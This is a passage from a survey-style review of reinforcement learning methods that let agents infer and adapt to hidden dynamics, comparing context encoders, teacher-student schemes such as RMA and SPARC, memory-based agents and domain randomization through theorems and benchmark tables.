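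The paper proves that a short window of transitions can capture nearly all the information about the context if observations far apart in time are almost independent. It also claims that DALI's recurrent state retains more of this information than DreamerV3's. But the inequality it proves is

I(c; h_DALI) ≥ I(c; h_Dreamer) − ε

where h is the recurrent state and ε is a small error. This allows DALI's state to contain slightly less.

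In another experiment, raising one of the embedding's eight components by one standard deviation made the imagined ball swing as if the string were shorter and gravity stronger. That component mixed the two quantities, which is understandable because the period of a small swing depends only on the ratio of string length to gravity.

### Feeding the context to the policy

The usual way to give a policy the context, whether true or estimated, is to append it to the state as extra inputs. This is called concatenation. Beukman and colleagues instead used a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Their Decision Adapter places a small network A between two layers of the policy. If x is the output of the earlier layer, the later layer receives

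x + A(x; H(c))

where the hypernetwork H turns the true context c into the weights of A. The policy can then process the same state differently in each context.

The Decision Adapter was compared with other context-aware methods on the earlier task of keeping a number near zero, with a single coefficient as the context. The agents trained on coefficients of −5, −1, 1 and 5 and were tested on 201 values from −10 to 10. Most context-aware methods did well on the training values, and the Decision Adapter did best outside the training range.

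Concatenation was fragile when the context contained irrelevant variables. In CartPole, where only the pole's length varied, Beukman and colleagues added variables that were always 1 in training and always 0 in the test. The methods did equally well without these variables, but the policy that used concatenation did much worse with 20 of them than the Decision Adapter did with 100. An input that is always 1 acts as a constant offset that the policy learns to rely on, and setting the input to 0 removes that offset. The Decision Adapter's hypernetwork receives the same changed inputs, but the state also reaches the next layer directly through the term x, which may limit the damage.

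The Decision Adapter performed worse as noise in the context increased, and it then did only about as well as concatenation. This matters for agents that must estimate the context from a few transitions.

### Why reversed controls call for multiplication

Suppose a robot needs a force u(s) in state s, and a hidden context c is 1 if its motor works normally and −1 if the motor is reversed. The correct action is c · u(s), so the policy has to multiply a function of the state by the context. A hypernetwork can do this directly, because the weights it generates from the context multiply the features of the state.

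Standard networks with concatenated inputs use ReLU units, which output max(0, x), so they compute functions made of flat pieces. Within each piece, the context can shift the action but can't change how the action responds to the state. Benad and colleagues used this to prove that no finite ReLU network with concatenated inputs can compute the product s · z exactly over a continuous range of s and z. The product's mixed derivative ∂²(sz)/∂s∂z is 1 everywhere, whereas that of a function made of flat pieces is 0 almost everywhere. A network with a hypernetwork can compute the product exactly.

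The proof does not rule out concatenation when c is known to be exactly 1 or −1. For s between −1 and 1,

c · s = |s + c| − 1

and two ReLUs are enough to compute the absolute value. But this solution is sensitive to errors in the estimate. If s = 0.1 and the agent estimates c as 0.8 instead of 1, the formula gives −0.1, which pushes the robot the wrong way. Multiplication gives 0.08, which is too weak but has the right sign. A larger network could first round the estimate to 1, so multiplication makes the problem easier to learn, not newly possible.

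DMA*-SH, the method of Benad and colleagues, combines a hypernetwork with an estimated context. A recurrent encoder reads a window of recent transitions. In training, parts of this window are randomly set to zero so that the encoder does not depend on any single measurement. The encoder outputs an embedding of eight positive numbers, in two groups of four that each add up to 1. A single hypernetwork then generates adapter weights shared by the dynamics model, the policy and the value function.

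Only the error in predicting the next state trains the encoder and the hypernetwork. The reward trains the remaining weights of the policy and value function, which must use adapters designed for prediction. This constraint is reasonable when the controls are reversed, because the dynamics model must reverse the predicted effect of an action and the policy must reverse the action. On the non-overlapping tasks of the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, replacing concatenation with the shared adapters raised the score from 0.75 to 0.80. A version with three separate hypernetworks, two of them trained on the reward, learned more slowly and earned less reward.

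Sharing also passes any error in the dynamics model's adapters directly to the policy. Benad and colleagues expect the method to be less suitable when the context changes the reward.

### Less information, better returns

DMA*-SH's embeddings contained less information about the true context than those of the versions with concatenation, yet it achieved higher returns. The point mass with a reversible force helps explain this. With 20 equally likely training contexts, an embedding that identified every one would carry ln 20 = 3.0 nats. One that showed only whether the force was reversed would carry at most 0.69 nats, but the agent needs that fact much more than the exact mass. In DMA*-SH, the embeddings for different masses overlapped, while those for normal and reversed force stayed apart.

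Benad and colleagues argue that differences in the embedding that don't affect the right action only add noise to the policy's training. They proved an upper limit on the variance of the policy's gradient, and this limit falls as the embeddings vary less. The variance may not fall with the limit, though, and the versions they compared also differ in architecture, so the experiments don't show that removing information caused the improvement. Less information isn't always better, either. In their reaching task, the agent benefited from knowing the length of its arm.

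### Teachers that know the parameters

A simulator can provide the true context during training, which gives an encoder a more direct target than the next state. *Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) trained a policy that received the true parameters, such as mass and friction, and then trained a second network to predict these parameters from the last few states and actions.

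Their first attempt did much worse than the policy given the true parameters. The second network had trained only on movements produced with correct parameters, so one wrong estimate led the robot into movements unlike those in the training data, and the next estimate was even worse. Yu and colleagues solved this by letting the robot act on the network's estimates, recording its movements together with the true parameters, and training the network again. After three to five rounds, the robot performed almost as well as it did with the true parameters.

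Outside the training range, the policy did better with the estimated parameters than with the true ones. A plausible reason is that the estimates stayed close to values the policy had seen in training, while it had never trained on the true ones.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, applied the idea to a four-legged robot. Rapid motor adaptation, or RMA, has two phases:

1. An encoder compresses 17 true parameters, including payload, friction and motor strength, into an embedding z of eight numbers. A policy that receives z learns to walk in simulation. Together, the encoder and policy act as a teacher.
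2. A student network learns to predict z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. It minimises ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is its prediction, and it trains on movements that result from its own estimates.

The student does not need to recover every parameter. If a heavier payload and weaker motors require the same correction, z can be the same for both. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of episodes with RMA, but in only 56.5% when it estimated the 17 parameters directly. A policy trained with domain randomization and no estimate succeeded in 62.4%.

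The true parameters can also be used to train a world model. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) adds a recurrent network that learns to predict the parameters and feeds its estimate to the model, the policy and the value function. Its average return over five tasks was 41% higher than that of DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. The reward also depended on the hidden parameters in two of those tasks, and over the three where only the dynamics varied, the gain was 24%. In one of these three, throwing a ball of unknown mass, a standard algorithm with no parameter estimator scored 946, while PrivilegedDreamer scored 789.

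Training a student only to predict a teacher's embedding doesn't teach it to seek information about the context, because the teacher already knows the context. In the earlier room with several doors, the teacher would walk straight through the right one, so the student would never learn to perform a test, even if a harmless one could reveal which door to take. If the student's history fits two contexts equally well, minimising the squared error also leads it to predict the average of their embeddings, which may suit neither.

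### Training teacher and student together

In RMA, the designers have to choose a finished teacher before the student can start learning. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) removes this step. Its method, SPARC (single-phase adaptation for robust control), trains the teacher and student at the same time. The student acts in the environment, and the teacher learns from the rewards the student collects. The student regularly copies the teacher's weights, except for those of its own history encoder, which learns to predict the teacher's current embedding. This embedding changes as the teacher improves.

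The researchers tested SPARC in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their mass, dimensions, engine and other properties were, trained on the most typical 80% and held out the rest, roughly 100 cars. The table gives the percentage of held-out cars that completed a lap, then the average lap time relative to the game's built-in driver, with unfinished laps counted as 2.

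| Agent | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 95% / 1.06 | 82% / 1.17 | 100% / 0.96 |
| Recent history as input | 93% / 1.08 | 87% / 1.12 | 99% / 0.96 |
| RMA | 97% / 1.06 | 78% / 1.30 | 100% / 0.97 |
| SPARC | 98% / 1.05 | 89% / 1.12 | 100% / 0.96 |
| True car properties as input | 91% / 1.13 | 90% / 1.12 | 85% / 1.14 |

Among the agents without access to the car's properties, SPARC completed the most laps overall. On Grand Valley, it completed laps with only about three more cars in every hundred than the agent without memory, and on Catalunya it had no advantage. Adaptation mattered more on the Nürburgring, a 25-kilometre track, but giving the policy its recent history brought most of the benefit. RMA also completed laps with only 88% of the training cars there, compared with SPARC's 96%, so its low score on that track is not mainly due to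 a failure to adapt to unusual cars.

The agent given the true properties was the fastest on all three tracks in familiar cars, but it often failed in unusual ones. As in Yu and colleagues' experiments, correct information about an unfamiliar context was sometimes less useful than an estimate.

Grooten and colleagues also tested the agents after an update changed the game's physics. With held-out cars, SPARC's rate of failing to finish was under 5%, compared with around 10% for the agent given the car's true properties, which did not describe the new physics.

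### Learning to adapt from reward alone

Recurrent agents such as RL² and Amago have no separate training target for the context. The reward trains the whole network, including what it stores in memory. Such an agent can learn to perform the harmless test in the room with the doors because the test leads to more reward later. Its memory can also represent uncertainty about the context, which a single estimate may not convey.

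Reward alone can be a weak signal for training memory, as in the puck-striking task of Aoyama and colleagues. When Kumar and colleagues gave their walking policy its history directly, without a teacher, it walked unnaturally and performed badly. But on the benchmark of Benad and colleagues, Amago nearly matched a policy that was given the true context, so reward alone can be enough, at least with a large network and many episodes.

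Some agents also update part of their network by gradient descent during the test. Lee and colleagues compared CaDM with GrBAL, which adjusts the weights of its dynamics model to fit the most recent transitions. On HalfCheetah, moderately outside the training range, GrBAL scored −44, while a model that did not adapt scored 1,027. But GrBAL scored only 117 within the training range, so the result is weak evidence on whether gradient updates help with new dynamics.

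METTA, by Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, updates a small memory network f_M instead of the dynamics model. At each step, the agent turns its latest state, action and reward into two vectors, k_t and v_t, and changes the memory's weights M so that k_t predicts v_t better:

M_t = M_{t−1} − η_t ∇_M ½‖f_M(k_t) − v_t‖²

Here η_t is a learned step size. If M were a single number, f_M(k) were M · k and k_t were always 1, this would reduce to

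M_t = (1 − η_t)M_{t−1} + η_t v_t

which is a running average that gradually forgets old evidence. With changing vectors, the memory can store different facts under different keys. Training on the reward determines how the agent constructs k_t and v_t, so that the updates preserve what is useful for acting. The memory starts afresh in each episode, but the agent also keeps a summary of every earlier episode in the same environment.

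Najar and colleagues switched the updates off to test what they contribute. On a maze task with a reward only at the goal, performance in new mazes fell sharply without the updates. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object to a hidden goal, the agent with updates did much better in its first episode than the agent without them, before it had any summaries to use. The updates made little difference when the goal was visible and the agent only had to recognise the type of task.

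These results are promising for adaptation within one episode, but the tests varied goals and types of task rather than the transition dynamics alone. Whether METTA is zero-shot is also debatable, because its memory consists of weights that change at every step, even though the policy's weights stay fixed during the test.

### When the dynamics change during an episode

An agent that keeps updating its estimate can respond if the context changes, but only as fast as it forgets old observations. Suppose the hidden bit in a very long corridor with unreliable keys flips after 500 steps. By then, an agent that counts all its observations has about 200 more for the old value than for the new one, and it needs about 500 more steps before its estimate switches.

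If the agent counts only its last 50 observations, its lead is about 20. Each new step also pushes an old observation out of the window, so the estimate reverses after about 25 steps. With a window of 10, this takes about 5 steps. But when the bit stays constant, the agent would press the wrong key on 10% of steps with a window of 10, compared with 0.2% with a window of 50.

CaDM, DALI, DMA*-SH, RMA and SPARC all use a window of recent steps, so old evidence eventually drops out. Kumar and colleagues tested RMA on a simulated robot whose parameters had a 1% chance of being redrawn at every step, so they changed about once a second. On roughly 40% of steps, the 50-step window would include at least one change. RMA's success rate in this test was 73.5%, compared with 76.2% for a policy that always received the correct embedding. The parameters had also changed during RMA's training, though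 less often.

On a real robot with plastic-wrapped feet, RMA succeeded in 90% of runs across an oily patch. In one run that Kumar and colleagues analysed, two components of the estimate changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed while it walked on the oil.

A recurrent agent has no fixed window, and how quickly it forgets depends on its training. It can learn to discount old evidence if the context sometimes changes during training episodes. Otherwise, it has no reason to, and may behave like the agent that counts everything. METTA's step size plays a similar role, but Najar and colleagues leave environments that change over time to future work.

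The table compares the four approaches. All of them need a reward to choose or train actions, so the second column lists only what trains the estimate or memory.

| Approach | What trains the estimate | Work at each test step | Tests with changes during an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-state encoder (CaDM, DALI, DMA*-SH) | observed transitions | encode recent steps; CaDM also plans | context fixed in the main tests |
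| Teacher and student (RMA, SPARC) | true parameters from a simulator | encode recent steps | RMA: about one change per second |
| Recurrent or in-context agent (RL², Amago) | reward | update a hidden state or search a stored history | Amago: context fixed on the benchmark |
| Memory updated by gradients (METTA) | reward | a gradient step in each memory layer | none |

A method may need too much computation per step to run on a robot. RMA's policy chooses actions 100 times a second, but the robot's small computer can update the estimate only 10 times a second. Because the two networks are separate, the policy can keep acting on the latest estimate between updates. The version whose policy took the history as direct input could run at only 10 steps a second. Transformers that attend to their whole history need more computation at each step as the history grows, while METTA's gradient step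 needs the same amount however long the episode has lasted.

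## How far beyond the training environments does adaptation carry?

An agent can fail in a held-out environment because it misjudges the dynamics, or because it never learned the right actions for them. Better inference solves only the first problem. Theory suggests that both problems grow with distance from the training environments, and experiments show that how much performance declines depends heavily on the task.

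### Coverage of the real environment

The guarantees of Chen, Hu and colleagues for finite families assume that the real environment is one of the M training environments. With continuous parameters, training almost never samples the real environment exactly. Their Theorem 4 therefore considers environments within a distance ε of it, and bounds the loss of the best average policy by a quantity of order

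D√(d_e H log(H·N)) / ν + Lε

As before, D is the diameter and H is the episode length. The quantities d_e and N measure the complexity of the family. If the dynamics are weighted sums of k known models, d_e and log N are both roughly proportional to k. L bounds how quickly the policy's return changes between neighbouring environments, and ν is the probability that training samples an environment within ε of the real one.

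We divide by ν for the same reason that the finite case has an extra factor of M. The policy with the best average performance may concentrate its losses near the real environment, in a neighbourhood that makes up only a share ν of training. The term Lε accounts for the remaining difference between environments in that neighbourhood and the real one.

This share, ν, shrinks quickly as the number of parameters grows. Suppose training draws each parameter uniformly from its range, and two environments count as close if every parameter differs by at most 10% of its range. For a real environment well inside the ranges, ν is 0.2 with one parameter, 0.008 with three and about 0.0000026 with eight. The first term of the bound is divided by ν. If the real environment is more than ε outside the training region, ν is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

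Widening the ranges therefore brings new environments into training but leaves less training near each of the old ones. Doubling the range of three parameters leaves one eighth as much. The actual loss may grow much less than the bound, since neighbouring environments often need similar actions. However, Chen, Hu and colleagues showed that the loss can be proportional to H without the smoothness condition.

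### What a finite training set leaves unknown

Theorem 4 also assumes that training finds the best policy for the whole distribution, whereas a real agent trains on a finite sample. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that having only a finite sample makes even a fully observable problem partially observable.

In their example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so standard reinforcement learning favours the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of maps correctly in new zoos, looking through the windows is better there, even though it was the worse strategy in every training zoo. Each new map shows where the otters are, but the robot hasn't seen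 enough maps to read it reliably.

Ghosh and colleagues formalise this uncertainty as an epistemic POMDP. Let P(M|𝒟) be the probability that M is the true MDP given the training evidence 𝒟, where M describes the behaviour of every context, including those the agent has never encountered. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP uses a single M, sampled from P(M|𝒟) and hidden from the agent. If the prior probabilities are right, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time.

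The best policy generally needs memory, because what happens during the episode is evidence about M. Ghosh and colleagues showed this with an agent that had to keep guessing an image's label until it was right. A standard agent repeated the same wrong guess forever on some new images. An agent that eliminated wrong guesses did much better on new images, though both performed equally well on the training images.

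Suppose the agent gives one label a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If it remembers its wrong guesses and rules them out, it needs 1.1 guesses on average. Without memory, it has to randomise, because always guessing the likelier label would never succeed in a tenth of episodes. Its best choice is to guess each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the label's own probability, here 0.75 and 0.25, which takes 1.6 guesses on average.

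When the dynamics are hidden, the agent is uncertain both about which context it is in and about how to act in contexts missing from training. Giving it the true context removes only the first uncertainty. This would explain why Grooten and colleagues' agent often failed in unusual cars even though it was given the true car properties.

Ghosh and colleagues also developed a practical method, LEEP. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for diverging from a combined policy. The combined policy favours any action to which at least one of the four gives a high probability. They tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates game levels automatically, using 200 training levels. LEEP beat PPO in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in the maze game, PPO's test return fell during training to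 below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

These results support hedging against uncertainty, but they give little evidence about adapting to hidden dynamics. Procgen levels differ in layout and appearance as well as dynamics, and much of the difference is visible on the screen. LEEP's policies also have no memory, so they cannot learn from earlier transitions in the episode.

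### Unseen combinations and unseen forces

*Scaling to Adapt*, from November 2026, tests whether experience in a new environment helps a model predict unfamiliar dynamics. Its world model receives up to 256 example transitions, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image. It then predicts the result of another action without changing its weights.

In one experiment, the researchers trained the model on nine movement rules, one at a time. Some rules rotated the controls, while others added wind or made the agent bounce off walls. The researchers then tested the model on ten pairs of rules that had never appeared together in training. Without examples, it predicted the next position correctly 31.6% of the time. With 256 examples, its accuracy rose to 69.3%.

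In another experiment, the controls moved a point mass with a force gain of −3, −2, 2 or 3 in training and −4 or 4 in testing. A negative gain reverses the force, so training already included reversals and only the strength of the force was new in testing. The model had to pick the correct next image out of 64, so guessing would succeed 1.6% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 11.7% without examples to 32.9% with 256.

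Another measure was how often an agent reached its goal when planning with the model. The table shows several results, first without examples and then with 256.

| Held-out dynamics | Prediction accuracy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, controls rotated by 90° | 33.9% → 98.9% | 0% → 65.1% |
| Grid, two cells per move | 48.6% → 87.8% | 3.1% → 8.9% |
| Grid, three cells per move | 48.9% → 67.3% | 1.6% → 4.2% |
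| Continuous map, horizontal movement halved | 89.7% → 93.4% | 40.6% → 41.7% |
| Point mass, force gain −4 | 13.0% → 34.3% | 21.9% → 47.9% |
| Point mass, force gain 4 | 10.4% → 31.6% | 10.4% → 53.1% |

The rotated controls were new to the model, but it had trained on 22 other rearrangements of the four directions and had apparently learned to work out a rearrangement from examples. Moves of three cells were harder because training included only moves of one and two cells. When the researchers held out moves of one cell instead, accuracy reached 100%, so extrapolation was difficult only for longer moves.

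An average can also hide that a model has missed a rule completely. In one test, a gate blocked horizontal movement in every second row. Examples raised overall accuracy from 66.8% to 87.3%, but accuracy on the moves the gate should have blocked fell from 52.6% to 0.4%. The model had learned to predict ordinary movement better, but it almost always predicted that the agent would pass through the gate.

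These experiments do not test adaptation within a single episode, because the agent received its examples before the scored task began. The examples came from random actions, as in the tests of Belief-FB.

### Better prediction and better control

In the table, prediction accuracy and control improve by very different amounts. With moves of two cells, accuracy rose by 39 percentage points, but the share of goals reached rose by only 6. For the point mass, a much smaller gain in accuracy helped the agent reach far more goals, probably because knowing which way the force acts is enough to move towards the goal, even if the predicted distance is wrong.

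Planning on the grid requires several correct predictions in a row, because the planner compares sequences of four actions. If the model predicted each step correctly 69% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all four steps right only 23% of the time. The planner reduces the effect of these errors by planning again after every move.

The agent also has to judge which predicted outcome is closest to the goal. To isolate this problem, the researchers replaced the learned distance estimate with the exact distance and converted each prediction to the nearest real state. With moves of two cells, the agent then reached 40.6% of its goals instead of 8.9%. With moves of three cells, it still reached only 10.4%, so the model's predictions were probably the main obstacle.

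More training did not reliably solve the problem. In the experiment with pairs of rules, 256 examples raised the prediction accuracy of the model trained with the most computation by 34.5 percentage points, close to the peak gain of 34.9. But the increase in goals reached was 26.6 points, down from a peak of 45.9 with less computation. The decline remained when the researchers used exact distances.

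The model's numerical prediction error kept falling on the training rules but rose on the unseen pairs. The researchers interpret this as overfitting to the training combinations. In a second grid world, where the agent must collect a key, more training generally improved both prediction and navigation.

### Falling back on robust behaviour

An agent that can recognise unfamiliar dynamics doesn't have to rely on its estimate of them. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) extends RMA's teacher–student approach with a gradual switch from adaptation to more cautious behaviour.

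The student in GRAM also receives a random input. At each step, it makes several estimates from the same history with different random inputs. Training teaches it to ignore the random input on familiar histories, so the estimates agree there. On unfamiliar histories, they tend to disagree. If μ is their average and v is their total variance, the policy receives

z = αμ + (1 − α)z_rob, where α = exp(−β · max(v − δ, 0))

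Here z_rob is a fixed embedding reserved for robust behaviour, δ is the variance the agent tolerates, and β determines how quickly the estimate's weight falls as v rises above δ. With β = 1, the two embeddings have equal weight when v exceeds δ by 0.69, and the estimate's weight falls to 5% when v exceeds δ by 3.

One policy learns both ways of acting. In some training environments, it receives the teacher's embedding and learns to adapt. In others, it receives z_rob while an adversary pushes the robot's body in about 5% of steps and learns which direction does the most harm. The environments alternate between the two modes, so the robot also has to recover from situations that arose in the other. Queeney and colleagues found that alternating made the policy more robust than keeping one mode for an entire trajectory.

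In the 2026 version, Queeney and colleagues report that GRAM performed strongly in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, in simulation and on a real four-legged robot.

However, the robot can only fall back on robust behaviour if its history looks unusual, and a weakened joint that it isn't using would leave the history unchanged. The robot also needs robust behaviour that works in its new environment. Learning to withstand pushes does not teach a robot to cope with reversed motors, which may require the opposite action in every state.

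### How broad should training be?

Widening the training range can turn an extrapolation test into an interpolation test, but it doesn't always raise the score. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared five levels of domain randomization on 18 simulated control tasks. Four of the levels varied the dynamics by scaling mass, damping, motor strength, friction and the length of the robot's parts.

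The narrowest of these levels scaled mass by 0.85 to 1.15, and the broadest by 0.5 to 1.8. One set of test environments used factors of 0.7 to 0.85 and 1.15 to 1.3, with similar shifts in the other parameters. The two broadest levels covered all of these values and the narrowest covered none, but the broader levels did not consistently do better. In a task where the agent spins an object with a robotic finger, narrow randomization did well without covering the test values.

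Training may cover the environments more sparsely than one would expect from the ranges. If training draws the five factors independently, the broadest level covers about 600 times the volume of the narrowest, so an environment inside both gets about 1/600 as much nearby training at the broadest level. Theorem 4 shows why this might matter, although its bound cannot predict the best range for a particular robot.

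Hamed and colleagues tested PPO, SAC (which learns from stored experience) and TD-MPC2 (which plans with a learned model), and found that none had a consistent advantage. All three sometimes benefited from randomization. PPO often reached a good policy in less time because it ran 2,048 environments in parallel, but the other two usually needed fewer interactions with the environment.

In their standard forms, these algorithms train policies that don't remember earlier transitions. A broader range forces such a policy to compromise between more environments, whereas an agent with memory could learn to distinguish them. The results therefore don't show that broader training fails to help adaptive agents. Hamed and colleagues reported transfer results only for the best training run in each setting, so they don't show how often training produces a policy that transfers well.

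### Contexts that change during training episodes

Another way to vary training is to change the context within an episode. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) did this in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*. Some of their schedules moved the context up and down smoothly, and others made it drift or jump. Every test, however, used a fixed context.

The length of the pole varied in CartPole, and the position of a payload varied in BipedalWalker and CarRacing. The policies had no memory, but some received the current context as an input. The table gives interquartile means over training runs, where each run's score is its average over familiar and unfamiliar test contexts.

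| Training | CartPole | BipedalWalker | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed context, visible | 429 | 31 | −86 |
| Fixed context, hidden | 410 | 92 | 104 |
| Best schedule, visible | 468 | 151 | −35 |
| Best schedule, hidden | 463 | 131 | 592 |

The best schedule outperformed fixed contexts in every comparison, with by far the largest gain in CarRacing with a hidden context. But Mráz and Biedenkapp chose it from many schedules by comparing scores in the test contexts, which probably exaggerates its advantage. They also did only five training runs per setting in CarRacing, and the results with a fixed, hidden context varied widely between runs.

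Since the policies had no memory, they could not have learned to infer the context over time. Mráz and Biedenkapp also checked whether changing contexts led CartPole agents to explore more. The agents visited between 6.5% and 6.8% of the possible combinations of position, speed, angle and angular speed, with no significant difference between schedules. The more likely explanation is that changing contexts stop a policy from specialising too closely in the few training contexts. In CartPole with unusually long poles, policies trained on fixed contexts often improved and then got worse as training continued, and many schedules reduced this decline.

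An agent with memory might instead learn to discard old evidence, which would be a disadvantage in the fixed test contexts.

In CarRacing, showing the policy the context made it perform much worse, although knowing the context should make the right action easier to choose. Policies that saw the context learned at first but got worse later, so the problem was probably unstable training rather than a lack of useful information.

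### Embeddings without parameter labels

RMA learns to estimate an embedding of parameters that its designers chose. Changes they didn't anticipate may not correspond to any embedding it has learned. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* presents an alternative, Latent Dynamics Geometries (LDG), which learns an embedding from how the robot moves.

Its encoder reads a window of recent states and actions and helps predict the next state. An additional loss pulls the embeddings of windows from the same environment together and pushes those from different environments apart. The reward also trains the encoder. The method needs to know which training windows share dynamics, but not the parameter values.

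The tests changed a property that had stayed fixed in training. Each cell lists the returns at low, normal and high values of that property. The low and high values were 0.5 and 2 times normal for mass, and 0.3 and 2.2 times normal for joint damping.

| Robot and property | Domain randomization, no memory | True parameters as input | RMA | LDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass | 778 / 3,011 / 809 | 625 / 2,545 / 2,747 | 3,092 / 3,102 / 563 | 3,154 / 3,434 / 1,349 |
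| Walker2d, damping | 4,734 / 4,696 / 4,651 | 3,667 / 3,389 / 4,237 | 4,117 / 4,139 / 4,096 | 5,342 / 5,320 / 5,349 |
| HalfCheetah, mass | 5,375 / 5,753 / 3,705 | 6,542 / 9,589 / 5,676 | 7,123 / 9,281 / 5,615 | 5,999 / 8,022 / 5,284 |
| Ant, damping | 3,443 / 3,909 / 4,228 | 2,011 / 3,182 / 3,122 | 1,567 / 1,033 / 666 | 4,797 / 4,804 / 4,789 |

LDG had the highest return at every damping value on Walker2d and Ant, but its returns hardly changed with damping. On Walker2d, the returns of the policy without memory hardly changed either. LDG led that policy by 624 at normal damping and by 608 and 698 at the unfamiliar values, so most of its advantage on Walker2d has little to do with unfamiliar dynamics.

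Changing the mass had a larger effect. Doubling it cut LDG's return on Hopper by 61%, a smaller drop than for RMA or the policy without memory. On HalfCheetah, RMA did better than LDG at every mass. The researchers suggest that LDG's smooth embeddings may suppress the quick reactions that this robot needs.

LDG can sometimes relate a new kind of change to those it saw in training. An encoder trained with varying mass and fixed damping still put unfamiliar damping values in order, presumably because both properties make the robot harder to move. This worked less well when the new property had a much stronger effect than those varied in training.

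### World models that fail when the rules stay the same

A model can also fail in a new environment even when actions have the same effects as in training. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained world models in one room of a grid world and tested them in three other rooms without further learning. The rooms differed in location and layout, but moving forward always took the agent one cell ahead unless something blocked it.

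When the model received the agent's global coordinates and direction, its prediction error was higher in the new rooms than in the training room. When it received the direction and the distances to nearby obstacles instead, its predictions stayed much more accurate. Giving it both kinds of information produced results in between.

Mesbah and Wu separated the effect of location from that of layout by placing an exact copy of the training room 26 or 39 cells away. The model that used coordinates made larger errors there, even though nothing relevant to the agent's movement had changed. TD-MPC, one of their two methods, still depended on location despite learning its own internal representation of the state.

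These results seem to conflict with *Scaling to Adapt*, where example transitions from a different layout helped as much as examples from the same one. But those models trained on many layouts and saw each map as an image. Mesbah and Wu's models trained in one room and had no way to use recent transitions, so their study tests how well old knowledge carries over, not whether an agent can adapt. Identifying the dynamics would not have been enough to solve the problem, because the rules for the agent's actions were already the same.

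### Where robustness beats adaptation

Adaptation depends on an accurate estimate of the dynamics. In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, the policy without memory did far better than RMA on Ant at all three damping values, including normal damping, so unfamiliar dynamics cannot be the main reason. RMA's estimates, or the policy that used them, were already unreliable in familiar conditions. On Walker2d, the policy without memory also had the higher return at every fixed damping value, but RMA did better when the dynamics changed slightly every 200 steps.

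The ranking changed again when one motor failed mid-episode. On Ant, the policy without memory scored 1,533 after the failure, compared with 1,003 for LDG and 72 for RMA. On HalfCheetah, RMA scored 2,862, LDG 2,071 and the policy without memory 1,593. LDG's embedding, which isn't tied to named parameters, therefore did not always handle an unexpected fault better than RMA did.

Kumar and colleagues had found that RMA succeeded more often than domain randomization on their simulated four-legged robot. They varied the relevant parameters in training, while these tests changed a property that training had held fixed. The studies also used different robots and learning algorithms, so we can't tell which difference caused the reversal.

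Results on broader training also conflict. In Grigsby and colleagues' experiments, varied training lowered the humanoid's error outside the training range, and inferring the context added little. Hamed and colleagues found no consistent benefit, but their broadest ranges were much wider and their policies had no history to help them distinguish the environments.

Robust behaviour can't replace adaptation when the environments require opposite actions, as with the reversed forces in *Scaling to Adapt*. But a wider parameter range doesn't necessarily create a need for adaptation. In Smirnov and colleagues' experiments, headroom in the windy room stayed low even as the possible winds became stronger, because the agent's position still indicated the wind.
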